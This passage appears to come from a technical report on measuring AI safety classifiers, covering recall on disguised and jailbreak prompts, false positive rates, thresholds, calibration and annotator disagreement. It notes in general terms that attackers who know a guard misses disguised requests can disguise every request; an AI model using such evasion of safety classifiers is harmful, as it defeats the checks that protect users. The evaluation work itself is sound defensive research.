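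Two real classifiers, GPT-4 and WildGuard, rank differently on the two parts of WildGuardTest. Rao and colleagues report that GPT-4 had the higher F1 on plain prompts (93.4%, against 91.7% for WildGuard), while WildGuard had the higher F1 on disguised ones (85.5%, against 81.6%). On the whole set, WildGuard was ahead by one point, 88.9% to 87.9%. The simple formula for combining recall does not apply to F1, but GPT-4 would have been ahead on a set with few enough disguised prompts.

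Dividing harmful items into plain and disguised is still crude, because some disguises are much harder to detect than others. Lin and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 3 on 282 jailbreak prompts from three attack methods in JailbreakBench. It caught 89.7% of them, compared with 51.3% of the disguised harmful prompts in WildGuardTest. Its recall by method was 98%, 93% and 76%, so a different mix of methods would have changed the overall recall even though every prompt was a jailbreak.

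Curated sets are not always harder than samples of real use. Liu and colleagues report miss rates for Llama Guard 3 that correspond to a recall of 99.0% on SimpleSafetyTests, 97.9% on HarmBench's prompts, 82.0% on XSTest, 65.1% on WildGuardTest and 50.0% on ToxicChat. Recall was lowest on ToxicChat, whose messages come from real users. This is probably partly because people who write harmful prompts for a test make the harm unmistakable, whereas users are often vague or only mildly offensive. Definitions also matter, because ToxicChat's labels follow a definition of offensive language from earlier research, while Llama Guard 3 has its own taxonomy.

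### The same arithmetic for benign items

If a share v of the benign items are hard ones, then

false positive rate = v × (rate on hard benign items) + (1 − v) × (rate on ordinary benign items)

WildGuardTest's benign items also form two groups, disguised and plain. The precision and recall that Lin and colleagues report for each part of the set are enough to recover the counts:

| Part of WildGuardTest | Prompts | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged after retraining |
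|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful | 341 | 175 (51.3%) | 314 (92.1%) |
| Plain harmful | 413 | 325 (78.7%) | 337 (81.6%) |
| Disguised benign | 455 | 32 (7.0%) | 128 (28.1%) |
| Plain benign | 490 | 12 (2.4%) | 14 (2.9%) |

The retrained model writes an analysis before its verdict. Nearly all of the false alarms this added came from disguised benign prompts, such as a role-play of an editor reviewing a controversial academic article. On plain benign prompts, the model raised only two more false alarms. It is much more likely to flag disguised prompts, whether or not they are harmful, and otherwise behaves much as before.

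This changes the estimate in the previous section, where the retrained model raised about 1,000 more false alarms per 10,000 prompts at a prevalence of 2%. That figure assumes that 48% of benign prompts are disguised, as in WildGuardTest. If instead 5% of a service's benign prompts and a quarter of its harmful ones were disguised, the retrained model would catch about 25 more of the 200 harmful prompts and raise about 140 more false alarms. Its F1 would still be slightly lower than the original's, at 44% against 47%. The choice between the two models depends on v, which can't be estimated from WildGuardTest.

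Benign items vary at least as much as harmful ones. The table below gives Llama Guard 3 8B's false positive rate by item source. The first three rows come from the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by a team at Ant Group, and the rest come from Liu and colleagues (2024). The 2024 results describe only this model.

| Benign items | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions on mathematics (MATH, GSM8K) and programming (MBPP) | 0.00% |
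| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | 0.05% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 0.25% |
| XSTest prompts | 2.8% |
| WildGuardTest prompts | 4.4% |
| ToxicChat prompts that people had read | 5.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 9.2% |
| SafeRLHF responses | 17.7% |
| HarmBench responses | 35.3% |

The rate on HarmBench responses is about 140 times the rate on general instructions. The rates in the first three rows may be slightly too high, because some of the flags may be correct. The *SingProbe Technical Report* calls these rates "apparent" because nobody had checked those datasets thoroughly for unsafe items.

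XSTest's safe prompts are designed to be hard to classify, yet Llama Guard 3 flagged a smaller share of them than of ToxicChat's benign messages. One reason is that the ToxicChat figure excludes the messages Perspective had screened out. Liu and colleagues used 2,491 benign messages, whereas the full test half of ToxicChat has about 4,700. If Llama Guard 3 passed all the excluded benign messages, its false positive rate on the full half would be 2.6%, almost the same as on XSTest.

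Lin, Wang and colleagues argued that leaving out these messages would have little or no effect on an evaluation. This is reasonable for precision, recall and F1, which don't use true negatives. But the false positive rate does, and leaving the messages out nearly doubles it here.

HarmBench's harmless responses are also difficult because they answer harmful requests, and an unsafe prompt can bias the verdict on a response. Liu and colleagues tested for this bias by replacing responses with a single blank space, which cannot be harmful. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt, and 16% after an unsafe one. The same bias helps the classifier on the other half of the set, where it missed only 3.7% of the harmful responses. Some of the 35.3% may also reflect doubtful labels, which a later section covers.

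A classifier's false positive rate can vary widely across a test set, even when all the items were made by one method. On GuardSet-X's legal items, Kang and colleagues report a recall of 49.2% and an F1 of 44.2% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which imply a precision of about 40%. If half of the items are harmful, the false positive rate is about 73%, so the classifier flagged a larger share of the safe items than of the harmful ones. The same calculation for the cybersecurity items gives a false positive rate of about 1%.

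Real traffic can be harder to classify than a curated test set. Llama Guard 3 8B's false positive rate on Wróbel and colleagues' random sample of Polish user prompts was more than three times its rate on XSTest.

An operator who takes a false positive rate from the wrong row can badly misjudge precision. Suppose that 95% of a service's benign messages are ordinary, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 5% are like the ToxicChat messages that people had read, with a rate of 5.0%. The overall rate is 0.345%. At a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 80%, precision is 70%. Applying the ToxicChat rate to all benign messages would give an estimate of 14%. Hard benign items still matter, since they are only 5% of benign messages but cause 72% of the false positives.

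### Sets filtered by one model's mistakes

A test set is especially hard for the model whose mistakes were used to select its items. Suppose three classifiers each miss 1,000 of 10,000 harmful items, giving each a recall of 90%. A curator then keeps only the items that the first classifier missed, so its recall on the new set is zero. The second classifier was developed independently and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, so its recall is still 90%. The third comes from the same base model as the first and shares half of its mistakes, so its recall is 50%.

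Phang and colleagues measured this effect with 18 language models and four existing tests, two of language inference and two of commonsense question answering. They filtered the tests with an adapted version of AFLite, which removes easy items in rounds. AFLite represents each item by a model's internal numerical encoding, then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data. If enough of these classifiers predict an item's label correctly, the algorithm discards the item. The rounds continue until few items qualify for removal. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation items.

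The remaining items were hard for every model. On MNLI, one of the inference tests, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After the test was filtered with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about a third right. The filtered sets were also unreliable for ranking models, because the order changed with the choice of filtering model. This was partly because scores were so close that a few items could move a model several places.

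Models did worst on sets filtered with their own base model. Nearly all fell in the ranking, typically by several places, and none rose. The filtering model and the tested model were trained separately for the task, so the shared weakness came from the base model. ANLI showed the same pattern with human writers. In its second and third rounds, people wrote items to defeat RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance, while most other models scored at chance. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about this result because few such datasets exist and they tested only two of the models used to collect them.

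The reasoning from these tests, which did not involve harmful content, applies to any set whose curator used a classifier's mistakes to choose items. It matters for guard models because many share a base model. Several versions of Llama Guard, for instance, are built on Meta's Llama models. If a curator had used one of them as the filter, the others would probably score worse than an equally good guard from another family. WildGuardTest avoids the most direct form of this bias because its designers did not select prompts by whether a particular guard model failed on them. GuardSet-X is more exposed to it because Kang and colleagues used feedback from models to refine the misleading text in some items.

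Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to judge how difficult a set is. They considered filtering with several models, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly across models. Using several would take more computation, and it would not stop the filter from favouring items on which annotators disagree, a problem discussed in a later section.

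### Why test on difficult items at all

Easy test sets soon stop distinguishing between classifiers. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 and one version of Aegis-Guard, a guard model from NVIDIA, both scored 100% on SimpleSafetyTests, and WildGuard scored 99.5%. On the disguised prompts in WildGuardTest, GPT-4 scored 81.6%, the same version of Aegis-Guard scored 74.5%, and WildGuard scored 85.5%.

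The best argument for curated sets is that they contain cases a random sample would rarely include. WildGuardTest has 341 disguised harmful prompts. At ToxicChat's jailbreak rate of 1.75%, an annotator would have to read about 19,500 random messages to find that many. Chu and colleagues' source of assistant conversations was only about 0.2% harmful, and if a quarter of the harmful prompts were disguised, the annotator would have to read about 680,000. Even then, most of the prompts found might belong to a few common kinds of harm, whereas WildGuardTest's prompts cover 13 categories.

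Coverage of this kind can show developers what to fix. Lin and colleagues found 78 harmful prompts in WildGuardTest that all three versions of their classifier missed. Many were undisguised prompts about private information or social stereotypes, such as one asking how to see who a partner is texting. The classifier missed them because it had too few training examples of those types of harm, which a single recall figure would not have revealed. Kang and colleagues likewise found that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 69.8% of the harmful items about cybersecurity but only 7.5% of those about code generation.

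Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic items may not match what people really write. Only 1,888 of the 86,759 items in WildGuard's training data were prompts taken from real conversations. When they removed those prompts, F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat but by only 0.2 on WildGuardTest, so a developer who looked only at WildGuardTest would have concluded that the real prompts hardly mattered.

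The value of w in past traffic also matters less when users can choose it. Someone who knows that a classifier misses half of all disguised requests can disguise every request, which makes w 100% for that person. An operator worried about determined misuse should therefore look at recall on disguised items separately, however rare they are in the logs. Even that figure is likely to be too optimistic, because a fixed test set doesn't reflect how a persistent attacker can adapt to the classifier.

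## Thresholds and the trade between precision and recall

Recall and the false positive rate depend on the threshold as well as on the test set. Lowering the threshold makes a classifier flag more items, both harmful and harmless. A published F1 score describes the classifier at one threshold, and the classifier can behave very differently at others. The testers may also have tuned that threshold on the test set.

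### One classifier, many operating points

The table shows how the imaginary classifier from earlier might perform at different thresholds on 500 harmful and 500 benign items. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 90% of harmful items and flags 5% of benign ones. The last two columns show results for the same recall and false positive rate in each row when only 1% of items are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Precision | F1 | Precision at 1% prevalence | F1 at 1% prevalence |
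|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 390 (78.0%) | 4 (0.8%) | 99.0% | 87.2% | 49.6% | 60.7% |
| 0.7 | 430 (86.0%) | 12 (2.4%) | 97.3% | 91.3% | 26.6% | 40.6% |
| 0.5 | 450 (90.0%) | 25 (5.0%) | 94.7% | 92.3% | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| 0.3 | 464 (92.8%) | 45 (9.0%) | 91.2% | 92.0% | 9.4% | 17.1% |
| 0.1 | 478 (95.6%) | 100 (20.0%) | 82.7% | 88.7% | 4.6% | 8.8% |

Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the point where the classifier flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. As the threshold is lowered, recall never falls, while precision usually falls but can rise for a while if the newly flagged items are mostly harmful.

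The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every harmful item above every benign one. For the classifier in the table, it is about 0.96. Like recall and the false positive rate, AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. But only about 4% of that area comes from false positive rates below 5%. The rest comes from thresholds at which the classifier would block more than 5% of harmless messages, so two classifiers with the same AUC can perform very differently at the thresholds an operator might use.

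The area under the precision-recall curve gives more weight to the high-scoring items, but it changes with prevalence. For the classifier in the table it is about 0.97 when half of the items are harmful and about 0.43 when 1% are. (Both figures assume straight lines between the points on the ROC curve.)

The area under the precision-recall curve is most useful for showing whether a change to a classifier improved its ranking or only moved its operating point. Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on Taiwanese prompts and tested it on 665 others, 133 of them harmful. The area rose from 0.654 to 0.970, which no change of threshold could have achieved. They also compared two smaller training sets, one with harmful prompts written by a language model and one without. The areas were almost identical, at 0.950 and 0.952. At the default threshold, the classifier trained with the extra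 prompts caught 128 harmful prompts and raised 5 false alarms, while the other caught 130 and raised 9, so the extra prompts had much the same effect as a slightly higher threshold.

### The exchange rate built into F1

F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of flagged items and the number of harmful items. Suppose a classifier flags one more item, with probability p of being harmful. The denominator grows by 1 and the numerator grows by 2p on average, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best policy is therefore to flag every item whose probability of being harmful is more than half the best achievable F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derived this result for classifiers whose scores are accurate probabilities. In the table, the best F1 is a little over 92%, so the best threshold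 is about 0.46.

Under this rule, one more catch justifies up to 2/F1 − 1 false alarms. That is about 1.2 false alarms when F1 is 92%, 3 when it is 50%, and 9 when it is 20%. This limit depends on the classifier's F1 rather than on an operator's choice, and it rises as F1 falls. Lipton and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a classifier whose scores carry no information gets its best F1 by flagging everything, which they consider undesirable because harmful items are usually rare.

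The best threshold also depends on the prevalence in the test set. The scores in the table are accurate probabilities when half of the items are harmful. For instance, 40 of the 48 items that score between 0.7 and 0.9 (83%) are harmful. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds that an item is harmful are 99 times lower, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 99 instead of 9 to 1, or a probability of 8%. The best F1 at this prevalence is at least 61%, so the classifier should flag items with a probability above about 0.30, which corresponds to a score of about 0.98. An operator who kept the threshold at 0.5, close to the best value on the balanced set, would get an F1 of 26%.

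Some testers report F2 instead, to put more weight on recall. In counts,

F2 = 5 × true positives / (5 × true positives + 4 × false negatives + false positives)

A miss therefore adds four times as much to the denominator as a false alarm does. By the same argument as for F1, the best threshold is a fifth of the best F2. On the balanced set in the table, F2 is 90.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and 92.7% at 0.1, and the best threshold is about 0.19. Choosing F2 at least expresses a preference for recall, but the exchange rate, now 5/F2 − 1, still varies with the classifier's score and with prevalence.

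An operator who can say how bad a miss is can do without either measure. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark released in July 2026, uses the formula

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the prevalence and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. At a prevalence of 1%, a threshold of 0.5 gives the classifier in the table its lowest cost only if a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as ten, the best threshold is about 0.91.

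Hu applied the formula to six general-purpose language models at their default settings. At a prevalence of 1%, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest weighted error total, even when a miss counted as much as ten false alarms. It missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 10% of benign ones, the lowest rate of the six. Because 99% of items are benign at that prevalence, false alarms made up most of its total.

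### Baszta at two thresholds

Górski and colleagues measured the effect of fitting a threshold to a set with almost no benign items. Their Polish classifier, Baszta, scores each text separately in five harm categories. For each category they fitted a threshold and a temperature, a number that divides the logit before it is converted to a score. A temperature above 1 pulls scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them toward 0 or 1.

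Baszta's crime threshold and temperature were first fitted on part of Gadzi Język, where nearly every prompt is crime-related. Lowering the threshold there catches more prompts and causes almost no false alarms. The fit gave a threshold of 0.025 and a temperature of 4.3, which together flag any text with a crime logit above −15.8, equivalent to a score of about one in seven million without the temperature. A typical safe text has a logit of about −3.3, far above that cutoff, and Baszta flagged every safe text as crime at this setting.

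Górski and colleagues then refitted the thresholds and temperatures, without retraining the model, on half of a more balanced set of 4,522 texts, 1,741 of them safe. They tested on the other half.

| Thresholds fitted on | Macro F1 on Gadzi Język | Micro F1 on Gadzi Język | Safe texts flagged | Macro F1 on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadzi Język | 0.700 | 0.932 | 100% | 0.742 |
| Balanced set | 0.496 | 0.778 | 5.5% | 0.952 |

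Anyone choosing by the scores on Gadzi Język would pick the setting that blocks every harmless message. Macro F1 on the balanced set does little to reveal the problem, since it is still fairly high at 0.742 because crime is only one of the five categories in the average.

The drop in macro F1 from 0.700 to 0.496 also overstates what an operator would lose. Macro F1 penalises Baszta for choosing the wrong category, and four of the five categories have fewer than 50 examples in Gadzi Język. In a separate test at the balanced setting, Baszta flagged 90.6% of the prompts in at least one category. The second setting is better for a service that only needs to block or allow a prompt.

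The 5.5% figure is probably optimistic, since the balanced set came from the same pool as Baszta's training data, and 4.7% of the set's distinct texts also appear in the training set. Górski and colleagues used it because they found no outside Polish set that contained safe texts, had matching categories and had not already been used to train Baszta.

### The revision of Bielik Guard

The developers of Bielik Guard made a similar trade in a released product. Wróbel and colleagues say that version 1.0 overreacted to crime-related content because of a badly set threshold, and that version 1.1 fixed this. For the smaller of the two models, the revision had opposite effects on the two kinds of test:

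| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on Gadzi Język | 70.2% | 55.7% |
| F1 on Gadzi Język | 0.817 | 0.712 |
| False alarms in 3,000 user prompts | 36 | 19 |
| Confirmed catches in 3,000 user prompts | 74 | 66 |

On Gadzi Język, the revision looks like a serious mistake because recall fell by more than 14 points and precision rose by less than one. On user prompts, however, it removed nearly half of the false alarms while catching about one-ninth fewer harmful prompts. Wróbel and colleagues prefer the new version because they think frequent false alarms make users distrust safety features or turn them off.

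Whether F1 on the user prompts rose or fell depends on how many of the 3,000 were harmful, which nobody measured. Version 1.1 has the higher F1 if that number was below about 121, and version 1.0 does if it was above. The change avoided about two false alarms for each additional harmful prompt missed, and an operator can judge that trade without knowing how many prompts were harmful.

The revision can't have been only a change of threshold, though Wróbel and colleagues describe it that way. The AUC on Gadzi Język, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.974 to 0.959, and the average error of the scores rose from 0.236 to 0.286. The developers may have lowered all the crime scores. If the published AUC pools the five categories, this would change it without changing the order of texts within the crime category. Or they may have retrained the model, and it came out slightly different.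 In either case, the two versions are not exactly two points on the same curve, and some of the lost recall may come from poorer ranking.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A tester can remove most of the effect of default thresholds by adjusting each classifier until it flags the same share of benign items, say 1%, and then comparing recall. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, did this for a guard model of the same name and several others. Their test set, ExpGuardTest, has 2,275 items about finance, medicine and law, many of them harmful requests phrased in technical language. The results for prompts include:

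| Guard model | F1 | Recall at default threshold | False positive rate at default threshold | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 89.5% | 2.4% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 75.3% | 3.2% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 58.2% | 9.3% | 35.5% | 50.6% |
| Llama Guard | 59.3% | 41.2% | 1.4% | 37.8% | 71.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 20.5% | 54.8% |

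ShieldGemma's F1 is very low on these subjects because its default threshold is much too high for them. When allowed to flag 5% of benign prompts, it catches more than half of the harmful ones, a larger share than Llama Guard 3 does. The original Llama Guard also overtakes Llama Guard 3 by a wide margin. ExpGuard has the highest F1 and the highest recall at every setting, but its training data came from the same process as the test set, so its lead may be smaller on other technical prompts.

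A high F1 can also hide poor ranking among the highest-scoring items. On the AEGIS2.0 prompts, WildGuard had a higher F1 than Llama Guard 3 (80.8% against 76.4%), but it flagged 41.2% of the benign prompts. When each classifier was limited to flagging 1% of the benign prompts, WildGuard caught only 4.6% of the harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 44.1%. Many prompts that AEGIS2.0 labels benign must therefore be among those that WildGuard scores highest. Some of them may be harmful under WildGuard's taxonomy, in which case the result reflects the difference in definitions as much as the quality of the classifier.

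The false positive rate chosen for a comparison can determine which classifier ranks higher. On WildGuardTest, Choi and colleagues report a recall of 55.0% for ExpGuard and 46.4% for WildGuard at a 1% false positive rate, but at 5% WildGuard is ahead, with 82.9% to ExpGuard's 76.5%. The two ROC curves cross, so neither classifier has the higher recall at every false positive rate.

Measuring recall at a 1% false positive rate requires enough benign items. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so the false positive rate is undefined, and Choi and colleagues leave the HarmBench results for this measure blank. F1 can still be calculated on these prompts, and it is nearly 99% for both WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. XSTest has 250 benign prompts, so a 1% rate allows only two false positives, and the scores of two or three unusual prompts determine the threshold.

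The fixed false positive rate also applies only to the test set's own benign items. A threshold that flags 1% of hard benign items will probably flag a smaller share of ordinary benign messages, but the test doesn't measure that share. An operator can instead set the threshold using benign messages from the service, then measure recall on a curated set at that threshold. Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. If ExpGuard's figures held for a service where 1% of prompts are harmful, its precision would be 47% at a 1% false positive rate and 16% at 5%.

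### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. Among items that it scores at about 0.8, for example, about 80% should be harmful. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester first turns each score into a confidence in the verdict, which is the score itself if the verdict is "harmful" and one minus the score if it is "benign". The tester then sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are correct:

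ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts. For 80 of them, its average confidence is 95% and 70 (87.5%) are correct. For the other 20, its average confidence is 65% and 12 (60%) are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 5, or 7 percentage points.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that guard models were overconfident, and more so on jailbreaks. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Choi and colleagues' ECE figures for the same guards and test sets are often about half as large or less. For WildGuard on ToxicChat, they report 5.6%, against Liu and colleagues' 19.8%. The lower figure is more plausible, because Choi and colleagues found WildGuard wrong on fewer than 10% of those prompts,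 and the ECE of a classifier that is overconfident in every bin can't exceed its error rate. The two groups probably calculated ECE differently, so their figures shouldn't be compared. Both found that calibration varies widely between test sets. In Choi and colleagues' results, ShieldGemma's ECE was 2.7% on ToxicChat and 43.3% on ExpGuardTest.

Dividing the logits by a single temperature can reduce overconfidence. Hu fitted a separate temperature for each of the six general-purpose models on half of the test items, and ECE on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues had much less success with guard models. They fitted the temperature on XSTest and applied it to other test sets, and WildGuard's average ECE on prompts only fell from 14.4% to 14.0%. The studies used different models, but a likely reason for the gap is that a temperature fitted on one kind of text doesn't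 suit another.

Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5. It also keeps the items in the same order, so it can't improve a ROC curve or a precision-recall curve. Górski and colleagues report that adding temperatures to fitted thresholds raised Baszta's macro F1 on part of Gadzi Język from 0.603 to 0.699. But within a category, any combination of temperature and threshold is equivalent to a different threshold alone. The gain must have come from thresholds that their search missed and a finer search could have found.

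A classifier can be well calibrated and still rank items badly. Hu tested this by assuming that human reviewers handle the half of the items on which a model is least confident, then counting the model's errors on the rest. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models in the main ranking, at 12.7%, but its error rate fell only from 32% to 25%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE, 16.8%, yet its error rate fell from 17% to 8%, because its mistakes were concentrated among its less confident verdicts. Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. The stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence computed from token probabilities for all six models, but it was worse at separating correct verdicts from mistakes.

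In the opposite case, a classifier ranks prompts well but its scores are badly scaled. An early version of Baszta had an AUC of 0.94 for self-harm on Gadzi Język, but its average self-harm score for the self-harm prompts was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 on the developers' own validation data. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed most of them. Its macro F1 over all categories was 0.178 at that threshold and 0.603 with thresholds fitted to Gadzi Język. Górski and colleagues conclude that the problem was calibration, not ranking. That explanation fits self-harm and sexual content better than crime, where the AUC was 0.72. However, the crime figure is based on just 15 prompts unrelated to crime.

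An operator who sets the threshold by measuring false alarms on the service's own traffic needs a classifier that ranks items well, but hardly needs it to be calibrated. Calibration matters when someone treats a score as a probability, for example in a formula that weighs false alarms against misses, or copies a threshold from one service to another. Calibration depends on prevalence, so a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set will overestimate the probability that flagged items are harmful when harmful items are rare.

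### Classifiers that return only a label

Many guard models return only "safe" or "unsafe", so their threshold is fixed and they have a single operating point. If the model always writes its more probable label, the threshold is 0.5. Chu and colleagues drew their precision-recall curves from first-token probabilities, but this isn't possible when a company offers the model only as an online service and hides those probabilities. Hu could not get token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, so left its expected calibration error (ECE) blank.

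A single operating point is sometimes enough to compare two classifiers. On Hu's items, GPT-5.4 mini and OLMo-2-7B both flagged about 10% of the benign content, but GPT-5.4 mini missed 19% of the harmful content and OLMo-2-7B missed 54%. GPT-4.1 mini is harder to compare with GPT-5.4 mini because it flagged less of the benign content (5.7%) but missed more of the harmful content (25%). Its token probabilities are available, so a tester could lower its threshold until it also flagged 10% of the benign content, then compare how much harmful content each model missed.

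Operators can still adjust the balance between precision and recall when a classifier has no adjustable threshold. Some guards, such as Qwen3Guard with its "controversial" label, have two operating points, a stricter mode and a looser one. An operator can also ask a general-purpose model to state its confidence, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same answer. In Hu's tests, neither method identified likely mistakes as well as token probabilities did, and counting matching answers did worse than asking for confidence.

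## Borderline content and what counts as an error

The calculations so far have assumed that every item has a correct label, which determines whether flagging it is a mistake. This assumption fails for borderline items, because careful annotators disagree about them even when applying the same policy. How a tester handles these items can change a score by tens of percentage points.

### One set of decisions, several scores

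Suppose a test set has 100 clearly harmful items, 100 clearly benign ones and 100 borderline ones. A classifier flags 95 of the clearly harmful items, 3 of the clearly benign ones and 60 of the borderline ones.

| Borderline items | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as harmful | 155 / 200 = 77.5% | 3 / 100 = 3.0% | 155 / 158 = 98.1% | 86.6% |
| Counted as benign | 95 / 100 = 95.0% | 63 / 200 = 31.5% | 95 / 158 = 60.1% | 73.6% |
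| Left out | 95 / 100 = 95.0% | 3 / 100 = 3.0% | 95 / 98 = 96.9% | 96.0% |

The classifier made the same 300 decisions in every row. The choice of row can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. A second classifier that flags only 20 of the borderline items, but is otherwise identical, has a lower F1 than the first if borderline items count as harmful (72.3%) and a higher F1 if they count as benign (87.2%).

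A tester could instead label the borderline items one by one. The first classifier's F1 would be 97.5% if every label matched its decision and 63.8% if every label were the opposite. Until someone settles the labels, the test shows only that F1 lies in that range. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of how people and language models label political texts, likewise develops bounds that do not require one true label for every text.

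### Why careful annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree because the policy is vague. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language". The ban leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson about it, so two annotators can read the same rule and reach opposite verdicts.

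Another cause is that the text does not reveal its author's intent. Many questions are dual-use, meaning the answer can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix probably wants to clean safely, but might want to hurt someone. The same doubt applies to questions about how much of a common painkiller is too much, or how to find devices on a network that still have their factory password. Annotators who interpret the policy the same way can still disagree because they imagine different users. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) note in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* that the labels in existing test sets often include no information about intent.

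Annotators also differ in values and background. In one conversation that Oesterling and colleagues examined, a chatbot's reply about tea for a cough could be read as medical advice. Most college-educated annotators labelled it unsafe, while most of those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

Each cause has its own remedy. The operator can rewrite a vague policy, give annotators more of the conversation when intent is unclear, and decide whose view to follow when values differ. But the causes overlap in practice. Oesterling and colleagues point out that making a vague rule precise often means choosing between values.

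### How much people disagree

The best-known measurements come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). For the main part of the study, the team selected 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. One "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". After the team discarded 19 raters for careless work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with three to five in most datasets.

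Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A trust and safety expert also labeled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the labels. The expert label differed from the majority of the raters on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert considered the reply unsafe in 30% of conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. Measured against the expert labels, a classifier that matched the majority perfectly would therefore be wrong on about a third of the set, and nearly all of its errors would be false negatives.

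Differences in values explain only part of this gap. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they probably knew the policy better. To find the reasons behind individual ratings, Oesterling and colleagues later fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and judged the user's messages as well as the reply. Others considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them.

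In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about prompts of moderate to high harm. Features of the prompt, such as whether it concerned harm to children, explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, far more than the raters' measured traits, which explained about 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

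Borderline items remain when language models replace human annotators. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons, and pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models with three trained coders and found that the models disagreed with the coders mainly on texts the coders also disagreed on among themselves. Disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find texts that need a clearer rule.

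### Why difficult test sets contain more borderline items

Most ordinary messages are far from the boundary of any policy. A curator who looks for items that classifiers get wrong is searching close to that boundary, where people also disagree. Suppose 1% of a service's messages are borderline, and a classifier's verdict differs from the annotator's label on half of them but on only 2% of the rest. If the curator keeps only the messages where the two differ, about 20% of the resulting set is borderline. Writing harmless items to resemble harmful ones has a similar effect, because people also hesitate when the resemblance is close enough.

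Not every curated set has many borderline items. Li and colleagues complain that safety datasets contain too many obvious extremes, which fairly describes SimpleSafetyTests, on which several classifiers score close to 100%. Designers can also remove some of the doubtful items, as WildGuardTest's did when they dropped labels on which no two annotators agreed. The share of borderline items is likely to be high mainly in sets selected for difficulty or, like PluriHarms itself, for disagreement.

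### Votes and agreement cut-offs

Borderline items are usually labelled by majority vote, which treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. With small panels, the result also depends heavily on chance. If 60% of all qualified annotators would call an item harmful, a random panel of three will label it harmful 65% of the time, and two such panels will give different labels 46% of the time. Panels of 101 would almost always reach the same verdict, but the other 40% of annotators might still have good reasons to disagree. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES data considered some replies unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. Training a classifier on the majority labels would leave out those objections.

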